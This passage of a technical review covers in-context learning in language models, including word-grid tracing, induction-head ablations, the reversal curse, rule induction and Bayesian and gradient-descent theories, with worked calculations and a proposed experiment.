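Lampinen and colleagues warn that this proves little, because adding one is such a common function. The model had also learned the order of letters, stations and presidents in training. A stricter test would supply the order in the context as well.

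### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, use a task of this kind called graph tracing. They place 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program starts at one word, keeps moving to a random neighbour above, below, left or right, and writes down each word it reaches. The model receives only this list and has to continue it. Any neighbour of the last word is correct, so the model's score is the total probability it gives to all of that word's neighbours.

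Llama 3.1 8B improved slowly at first and then much faster as the list grew. Its activations changed too. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits, but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one.

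To measure the match, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose that three words A, B and C lie in a row, and that the model places them at 0, 1 and 2 on some scale. The energy is 1² + 1² = 2. If it placed them at 0, 2 and 1, the energy would be 2² + 1² = 5. (Placing all the words at the same point would give zero, but the plots rule this out.) In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues took this to suggest that the model learns the layout first and then uses it to predict.

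When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the usual order of the days still dominated the model's activations, and the new ring appeared only in weaker directions. The model nevertheless learned to predict which days were neighbours in the new ring.

### A map or a by-product?

A model can predict the next word without a map. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so the model can find an earlier "apple" and copy whatever followed it, as induction heads do. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested this by switching off heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 60% without the four strongest induction heads and to 40% without the top 32, but stayed at about 85% when random heads were removed. The grid remained in the activations even with all 32 induction heads switched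 off, so a model can have the grid and still predict badly.

The grid may even be a by-product of copying. An induction head relies on an earlier head that copies information from the previous token. In a random walk, the previous token is always a neighbour on the grid, so each word's average activation includes a little of its neighbours' activations. To show that this could be enough to produce the grid, Arditi gave each of 16 words a list of random numbers, then added the average of its neighbours' lists. A plot of the results showed a clear grid.

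This simple model doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in Llama, where the copying heads are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which the activations converge gradually along the context as well as from layer to layer.

But the grid seems to have some use. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that best captured it, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 of the copying heads instead lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. Copying therefore accounts for most of the performance, and the grid seems to be part of how the copying works.

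In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and a real grasp of the layout work in parallel. They transferred late activations from a walk on one layout into a walk on another. This raised the probability of neighbours from the first layout, even for pairs that had never occurred in the second walk. But the activations came from a long walk that had probably included those pairs, so they may just have carried over an answer the model had already found by copying.

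### Using the grid for something else

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open post-trained models (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B) can use such a layout for other purposes. The words lay on a grid or a line of 16 or 25 positions. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Each condition used 1,000 random assignments of words to positions, with contexts long enough for the layout to show in the activations.

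In the first experiment, the models only had to give a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they just had to continue it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply, although only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer. The layout was about equally clear in the activations in both cases, and longer walks didn't help.

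This result fits the copying account. After the gap, the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk, so an induction head has no useful match to copy from. Lepori and colleagues describe the layout as largely "inert", meaning a researcher can find it in the activations but the model doesn't use it for the task.

In the second experiment, the prompt continued with pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. If "wing" was two steps below "city", the answer for "city" was "wing". The prompt usually included ten examples, but only six for this rule on the small grid, because just eight of the grid's words had another word two steps below them.

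A model can do fairly well on "one step down" by naming any word that appeared next to the given one. On the line of 16, the rule applies to 15 words. The first of these has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so guessing succeeds

(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 ≈ 53%

of the time. The corresponding figures are 52% for the line of 25, 33% for the small grid and 31% for the large one.

On the small grid, the models got about 40% right with both rules. For one step down, that is only seven points better than guessing. Lepori and colleagues give no baseline for two steps down, where the answer never appears next to the given word in the walk, but a model could still get a third right by elimination. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so a model that only avoided repeating words would choose among the remaining three. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence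 that the models used the grid at all.

The rule itself was not the models' main difficulty. When the prompt listed every word with its coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the small grid with both rules. Showing them three completed rounds of the task first did not help, so they probably weren't just failing to see that the examples were related to the walk. Their activations matched the layout less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models had partly lost the layout by the time they needed it.

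The same grid was far more useful when written as a list than when implicit in a walk. A model that could write the list itself might not have this problem.

### Putting a rule into words

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tested whether models could state a rule they had seen only in examples. They used 24 tasks, such as forming plurals and rewriting sentences formally. The prompt presented five input-output pairs as the work of a friend following an instruction, and the model had to state the instruction. To score the model's answer, the researchers gave it to InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, with new inputs and no examples.

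Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average, those by InstructGPT 43.6 and those by the original GPT-3 only 6.5. Given the same number of examples, models could reach 80% or more on most of the tasks by answering directly, so doing a task was easier than describing it. But GPT-3's score may understate what it had inferred, because as a base model it often continued the story with "The friend's output was:" without giving an instruction. InstructGPT's mistakes revealed more about what it had inferred. For example, one of its instructions for a task that asked for opposites was "Reverse the input".

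Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, compared stating a rule with using it. In one task, the prompt gave five input-output pairs from a hidden function ax + b. For example, if 4 gives 67 and 9 gives 167, the slope is 100/5 = 20 and the function is 20x − 13, so 15 gives 287. GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly 30% of the time from examples alone and 96% of the time when the prompt stated the function.

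Having the model propose five functions and then use the most promising one also helped considerably. Writing down the function probably helps because the model can then calculate the output from it. To answer directly, the model has to work out the slope, the constant and the output before it writes anything.

The two abilities didn't always go together. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, stating the right function had almost no correlation with answering correctly from the examples. In an invented language where "lug" meant blue and other words meant "repeat", GPT-4 Turbo translated better with its own rules, some of which were wrong, than with the correct ones.

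Having models write down the rules first mostly did not help with Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers. The GPT models identified only four or five of its 18 listed grammatical features from example sentences, so the rules they wrote were a poor guide. Most models also struggled to use a correct word list and grammar sketch.

### Reasoning about the grid

A reasoning model could in principle describe the grid in its reasoning and then apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on the rule tasks, giving them either 1,500 steps of a walk or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. Some had partial success on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

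Here too, the models could apply the rule, since both Gemini models did almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. They could often recognise the layout, too. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the question didn't require them to put any words in the right places. Hints about the grid's size and the nature of the rule improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect. The hard part seems to have been turning a long walk into a correct map.

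Reasoning could also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with reasoning switched off, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's activations may have represented the layout better than its written reasoning did. If so, a model that writes out a faulty map may rely on it.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones have done better at similar tasks. GPT-6.1-Terra did well on the graphs of fruit names described earlier, though with over three times as many demonstrations as in Lepori and colleagues' main tests. GPT-6 Astra's planning in ARC-AGI-3 is also much closer to flexible use than predicting the next step of a walk is.

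### The same facts in context and in the weights

Models can much more easily reuse facts that the context states in sentences. Given the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" in its prompt, a model can usually say who directed the film. A model that learned the same sentence through fine-tuning often can't. Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on descriptions followed by names. It then produced the right name from a description 99.9% of the time, but never the right description from a name. When the fact was in the prompt instead, four sizes of GPT-3 reversed it 97% to 100% of the time.

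That comparison favours prompting, because the prompt contained only the one relevant fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made it fairer by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole fine-tuning dataset as context, or an eighth of it for the largest datasets. They also replaced most of the content words with nonsense so that the model couldn't rely on facts from its original training.

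| Facts supplied | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional celebrity's name, then a description | The name from the description | Context almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Context much better |
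| Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Context moderately better |
| Only the parent category of a new category | Everything that follows from it | Context hardly better |

The last two rows come from a set of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, with "gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded.

The direction of training probably explains much of the gap. Fine-tuning on a name followed by a description makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the description. With the sentence in context, the model can use both halves to answer the question, and attention can go from either to the other. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question.

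Learning from context didn't always work better than fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse from context on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered accuracy from context considerably, so unfamiliar words may make a long context harder to use. Fine-tuning did allow some reversals within the set of categories, where other facts could point to the same answer. For instance, a model that learns "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has another reason to associate eagles with birds. The researchers didn't test reasoning models, which could restate a fact before using it.

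Fine-tuning works much better if a model first draws inferences from the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model read the data in context and write out reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often gave better results than putting the original data in context. The additions stated only what the original facts already implied, but in a form that the fine-tuned model could use.

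In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers tested when such extra text helps. They invented a procedure resembling differentiation, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and powers follow odd rules, and fine-tuned the model on eight examples. The model did better when each training answer began with a remark identifying the type of problem, such as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. The same remark after the answer didn't help, and neither did remarks written by a language model instead of a program.

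The researchers suggest that the benefit may come mostly from what the model writes when it answers, and less from what it learns in training. A remark can affect the answer only if the model writes it first, because it is then part of the context from which the model produces the answer.

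## What must a theory explain once the definition is wide?

A theory of few-shot prompts has to explain how a model gets from `hello->bonjour` and `thank you->merci` to "au revoir". Under the wide definition, a theory also has to explain how an instruction, a role, a number series or the result of an action changes what the model does next. Theorists have tested their ideas mostly on input-output pairs, but some of the mathematics applies to more kinds of context than they have tested.

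### Predicting when the task is hidden

The most general account is older than GPT-3. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, assume that a hidden process θ generates each sequence, and that each process turns up in training with probability P(θ). If the loss is the usual negative logarithm, the best possible predictor is

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

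where the sum runs over all the processes. It averages what each process would produce next, weighted by how probable that process is given the sequence so far.

In the earlier example, two kinds of coin are equally common, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. After one head, the probability that the coin is the first kind is 0.9, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that reaches the lowest possible average loss must output 0.82, whatever method it uses, so nobody has to program this calculation.

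The formula also limits the total extra loss from not knowing the task to −ln P(θ), compared with a predictor that knew θ from the start. With 1,000 equally common tasks, the extra loss is at most 6.9 nats over the whole sequence, however long it is.

Training also determines which explanations to prefer. The series 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5, but the rule t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also fits all four numbers and gives 29 next. The best predictor favours 5 if simple counting was more common in training than the other rule.

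The mathematics doesn't require pairs. The hidden process could be a translation rule, a seasonal pattern or a persona, and the equation for belief in a persona is the two-hypothesis case. But the argument assumes that the true process was among those in training and that the network reaches the lowest loss. Much of the later work tests what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

### Prompts that don't look like documents

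A few-shot prompt is an odd piece of text. A biography might go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but a prompt made of names and nationalities jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked whether a model trained on ordinary documents could still work out the task. They call the hidden process a concept and write the same average as

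p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In their setting, each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. Every example in a prompt provides evidence for the right concept, θ*, over a rival, θ. Every jump between examples adds noise, because it is improbable under all the concepts. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows if, for every rival,

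Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the average evidence from each token j of an example, and the right side bounds the noise from the example's unnatural start and the separator before it. Longer examples therefore help, even if only the input gets longer.

To test this, they generated 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained small transformers and recurrent networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When all the training documents came from one concept, extra examples didn't help. Both kinds of network learned in context, but the recurrent networks did better. With the smallest vocabulary, the recurrent network scored 95.8% and the largest transformer 84.7%.

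Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This doesn't refute the theory, because order can carry some information for a model that treats the prompt as one continuous document. Order is therefore a weaker test of Bayesian inference than it would be for a learner that treated the examples as independent.

The models failed on prompts from five concepts that were missing from training. The proof excluded this case by assumption, and a theory of selection alone can't explain how a model learns a function it has never encountered.

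### How many tasks make a model generalise?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this case with linear functions. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients, w, and the prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of M tasks, whereas Garg and colleagues drew new coefficients for every prompt.

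They could calculate two ideal predictors. The first knows only the M training tasks and averages them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other allows for any coefficients drawn from a bell curve, and its answer is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs and y the outputs.

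A single coefficient is enough to show the difference. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, the true slope is now 2.2, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment. Suppose also that every example happens to be x = 1, y = 2.2.

| Examples | Average of the training tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

More examples make the first predictor worse, because they convince it that the slope is 3, the nearest value it knows.

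With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression much faster than the first predictor did. Generating more data from the same set of tasks made the model favour those tasks when there were up to 16,384 of them, but moved it towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. Larger networks needed more tasks before extra data moved them towards ridge regression.

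Raventós and colleagues call the general solution "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best predictor on the training tasks. The transformer solved new problems because it did not fully minimise its training loss. Ortega and colleagues' argument can't explain this, since it applies only to a network that has reached the minimum.

### Trading loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers an explanation. Its authors treat the two solutions as competing hypotheses, a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G, and treat training as a gradual change in the odds between them:

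log odds of M = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K is a predictor's complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest file. The constants γ, α and β are fitted. The network's output is an average of M and G, weighted by these odds.

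Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. A memorising predictor has to store every task, which makes it complicated when there are many. But it also has the lower training loss, and this advantage accumulates with N. The network may therefore generalise first and memorise later, as Singh and colleagues' character network did. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

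N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would quadruple the time. Adding tasks raises K_M and shrinks ΔL, which delays the switch more than proportionally, possibly beyond any realistic amount of training.

The researchers tested the equation on linear regression, a classification task and an urn task, in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. They fitted the three constants to some training conditions and predicted the transformer's outputs in others. For linear regression, the equation explained 97% of the variation in those outputs on average. Wider networks behaved as though the penalty on complexity were smaller, and they memorised more. The equation also led the researchers to disagree with Raventós and colleagues about models trained on large numbers of tasks. In the urn task, they found that even these models drift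 slowly towards memorising.

The fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors are enough, whereas Park and colleagues' Markov chains needed four. The paper argues that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, because a general solution can be the rational choice for a learner that prefers simplicity. That is reasonable, but it makes the Bayesian claim hard to refute, since a suitable preference can make many behaviours look rational. The forecast of N* is therefore a better test of the theory than whether the learning can be called Bayesian.

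Another test doesn't require knowing the prior. A Bayesian learner that treats the order of the examples as irrelevant can't expect its own prediction to drift in a known direction. After one head from the coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so its expected value after the next toss is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that large language models violate it, so even if their behaviour is roughly Bayesian, they don't carry out exact Bayesian updating.

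### Gradient descent inside attention

The theories so far describe a network's outputs, not how it computes them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose a mechanism. Suppose that a learner wants a matrix W that predicts y from x, and measures its error on the N examples in the prompt by

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

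ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after this step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query)

The linear attention layer described earlier can compute the same thing if its keys are the examples' inputs and its values are the examples' outputs. With the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3), η = 1 and a query of 2, the prediction is ½ × (3 × 2 + 3 × 2) = 6, which is correct for y = 3x.

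Von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on linear functions of ten numbers, with ten examples per prompt. The trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. When the test inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent failed in the same way. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs.

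The match was worse with the softmax attention that standard transformers use. The main experiments also put each input and its output into a single token. With separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only one step of gradient descent, apparently because it used its first layer to join each input with its output. The researchers extended the account to curves such as sine waves by adding feedforward layers, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends it to classification.

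*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) distinguishes the algorithms a transformer can implement from those it will learn in training, since implementing an algorithm requires particular weights. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a different algorithm for linear regression, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

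Both algorithms need outputs to learn from. The instruction "multiply by 3" contains no pairs of xᵢ and yᵢ, so there is no prediction error to reduce. Von Oswald and colleagues expected to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Under the wide definition, their result is a possible explanation of one of the kinds of in-context learning in the table.

### An unfamiliar instruction

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to prompts that contain instructions as well as examples. One case is from Indian English, where "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers". A model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. Can examples of the intended task correct this association?

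For a task t, a shared instruction i and N independent examples, they write the probability of the prompt as

p(prompt | t) = p(i | t) × p(x_query | t) × Π p(xₙ, yₙ | t)

The instruction contributes only one factor to this product, even if the prompt repeats it beside every example, because the copies are not independent evidence. Each new example adds another factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruction favours "undo" over "reply" by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours "reply" by 4 to 1. Five examples just outweigh the instruction, because 4⁵ is 1,024. With ten examples, the combined odds favour "reply" by about 1,000 to 1.

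If every example comes with its own misleading instruction, the evidence for the wrong task accumulates too. Suppose each instruction favours the wrong task by 5 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 4 to 1. Each pair then favours the wrong task by 5 to 4, so adding more pairs strengthens the evidence for the wrong task.

Zero probabilities cause a difficulty. If training never paired an instruction with the intended task, p(i | t) is zero for that task, and no number of examples can bring it back. Tong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a familiar instruction and moving gradually towards the unfamiliar one through the space of token vectors. They extend the evidence ratio mathematically along this path and assume that it stays finite. For a shared unfamiliar instruction and enough examples, this gives the bound

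|M(y | prompt) − p(y | x_query, t*)| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

M(y | prompt) is the probability the real model gives answer y, and the other probability is the correct one for the intended task t*. α measures how well the examples separate t* from its closest rival. β contains everything that doesn't grow with N, including the instruction's contribution. ε is the gap between the real model and the idealised predictor.

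The exponential fall therefore applies to the idealised predictor. The real model's error becomes negligible only if ε also becomes small, which requires further conditions. The proof also assumes a finite set of tasks that includes t*, and examples that can distinguish any two tasks. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that training data can't determine the right value for an instruction that never occurred with the task, and they assume the model has the extended ratio.

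### Testing the bound

In one experiment, Qwen3 235B added three-digit numbers after seeing 1 to 50 examples. When every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the probabilities of the correct digits at first changed a lot with each new example, then settled. When the signs varied between ×, / and −, the probabilities stayed erratic. This is the predicted contrast, but it comes from one fixed question, and nobody knows whether Qwen's training data ever paired these signs with addition.

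Accuracy also depended on how clearly the examples identified the rule. Pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "capital" and "largest city", but pairing Australia with Sydney fits only "largest city". In a similar task about countries and sports, accuracy was 60% with eight examples that identified the rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

To control the evidence exactly, the researchers trained small transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, where numbers wrap around after 16. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it doesn't help identify the operation, while some other pairs give three different answers. When every example was informative, the transformers' error fell from 50% with one example to 6.3% with eight, 1.4% with 16 and 0.3% with 32, then hardly changed at 64. As the theory predicts, more informative prompts did better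 at every length up to 32 examples. The rate of improvement fits the theory less well. The ideal predictor's error was already below one in a billion after eight examples, so most of the transformers' remaining error was ε, which the exponential term doesn't describe.

A further experiment tested whether copies of an instruction count only once. The examples were all useless, so the transformer had to rely on the instructions. In networks trained on prompts that mixed repeated and distinct instructions, extra copies had no detectable effect and extra distinct instructions did, as predicted. Each distinct instruction shifted the model's preference in the right direction, but by only about 0.0003 nats. The experiment's probabilities imply a shift of about 2.6 nats for an ideal learner, so these networks had hardly learned to count the evidence.

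Tong and colleagues also trained small models on x + 1, 2x and x − 3, again modulo 17, and tested them on 2x − 1, which results from doing the three in order but never appeared in training. When asked for the answer directly, the models were wrong about 96% of the time, even with 64 examples. With a plan that took them through the three familiar steps, the error rate fell to 0.8%. An equally long plan containing unfamiliar steps left it near 90%. The researchers supplied the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could find the steps themselves.

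### What the theories leave out

| Theory | Main setting | Kinds it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential prediction, Ortega and colleagues | Any mixture of sequence generators | All kinds of prediction, in principle |
| Latent concepts, Xie and colleagues | Artificial documents | Few-shot prompts, and roles if a persona counts as a concept |
| Gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues | Small attention networks | Learning from pairs |
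| Task diversity, Raventós and colleagues | Linear functions | Learning new functions from pairs |
| Loss against complexity, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Regression, classification and urns | Learning from pairs, and estimating frequencies |
| Unfamiliar instructions, Tong and colleagues | Modular arithmetic and Qwen3 | Instructions combined with examples, and tasks with a given plan |

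Action is the largest gap. Most of these equations take the context as given, so they don't cover when a model should try something to learn from the result. Ortega and colleagues extend theirs to agents. One of their training schemes produces Thompson sampling, and another produces the strategy with the highest expected reward over the whole sequence. But both schemes are for training agents, and they don't explain exploration by a model that learned from other people's text. Such a model may also mistake its own actions for evidence.

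A less obvious gap is how well a model can put what it has learned to new uses. In the Bayesian equations, the hidden process determines everything that could follow, so an ideal predictor that had inferred a grid of words could also identify the word two steps down, provided that training included such questions. Lepori and colleagues' models mostly couldn't do this, and a theory of the ideal predictor can only count the failure as error. In Tong and colleagues' bound, that error is part of ε, and no theory here predicts which uses will make ε large.

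### One fact, three presentations and three uses

Lampinen and colleagues want more research on how the kinds of in-context learning interact. For example, a study could keep one fact fixed, that a dax is red, and vary how the prompt presents the fact and what the model has to do with it.

Every prompt would begin by stating that each object is red, blue or green, and that each colour has exactly one name, dax, wug or fep. It would then give the names of two of the colours.

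- **Examples:** red cup, dax; red ladder, dax; blue cup, wug; blue ladder, wug.
- **Definition:** a dax is red, and a wug is blue.
- **Exclusion:** a wug is blue, and a fep is green.

The remaining name can be worked out by elimination, so all three prompts contain the same information. Half of the exclusion prompts would use examples instead of definitions, so that exclusion isn't tied to one format. Each prompt would end with one of three questions.

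| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Is a red chair a dax, a wug or a fep? | Dax |
| Choosing | Which is the dax: a red chair, a blue lamp or a green spoon? | The chair |
| Combining | "Mo" means large. Which is the mo dax: a large red chair, a small red lamp or a large blue spoon? | The chair |

This makes nine combinations, each with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The words, colours and objects would change at random between prompts. The model would answer immediately in one version and reason first in another, because written reasoning might turn every presentation into a definition.

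Suppose that one shared mechanism turns each presentation into the same internal record of the fact, and every use reads from that record. A presentation that leaves a weaker record should then harm all three uses. In the simplest case, the log odds of a right answer would be

log odds = a + (effect of presentation) + (effect of use)

As an invented example, suppose the log odds of a correct answer after a definition are 3 for naming, 2.5 for choosing and 1 for combining. If exclusion lowers the log odds for naming by 1.5, it should lower the other two by 1.5 as well. Accuracy would then fall from 95% to 82% for naming, from 92% to 73% for choosing and from 73% to 38% for combining. The analysis has to use log odds because these equal drops become unequal when measured in percentage points.

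If separate mechanisms were at work, the best way to present a new word would depend on how the model had to use it. Naming might work best after examples, because both go from an object to a word, while choosing might work best after a definition, because both start from the word. A model could also name and choose well after exclusion but fail at combining, if nothing connected the eliminated name to the new word "mo".

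A regular pattern of scores wouldn't be conclusive, since separate mechanisms could happen to have similar strengths. Researchers could train small transformers from scratch on eight of the nine combinations and test them on the ninth, leaving out a different one each time. A shared mechanism should carry over to the missing combination and raise accuracy above the roughly one third expected from separate mechanisms.

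They could also record the model's activity after a definition of dax as red and copy it into a prompt whose examples make dax blue. If the model uses a shared record, the copied activity should change the answer to red in all three uses. A mixed result seems most likely, because function vectors from instructions and from examples partly overlap. An ideal Bayesian predictor would get all nine combinations right, so even a mixed result would be useful, since the pattern of failures would show what the theories need to add.

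### The case for narrow studies

Linear functions and input-output pairs remain useful under a wide definition. Raventós and colleagues could find a threshold in the number of tasks because they controlled that number and could calculate the best predictor on either side of the threshold. Neither is possible with web text. Because Xie and colleagues knew exactly which concepts the training documents contained, they could show that their models failed on unseen ones.

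Narrow settings also permit proofs. For a single layer of linear attention on linear regression, theorists have proved that weights implementing gradient descent achieve the lowest possible training loss. There is no comparable result for a language model following an instruction. Claims about narrow settings can also be more precise, which makes them easier to correct. For example, gradient descent and a method that uses curvature improve at different rates on the same regression problem, so researchers can measure which one a transformer resembles more.

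A result about input-output pairs may not hold for everything else a prompt can do. The dax study would also be narrow, with three colours, three names and a known answer to every question, but it would include definitions and elimination as well as examples. Slot-machine tasks give researchers the same control when they study how a model acts, because the best strategy is known and the researcher can set exactly how much each pull reveals.
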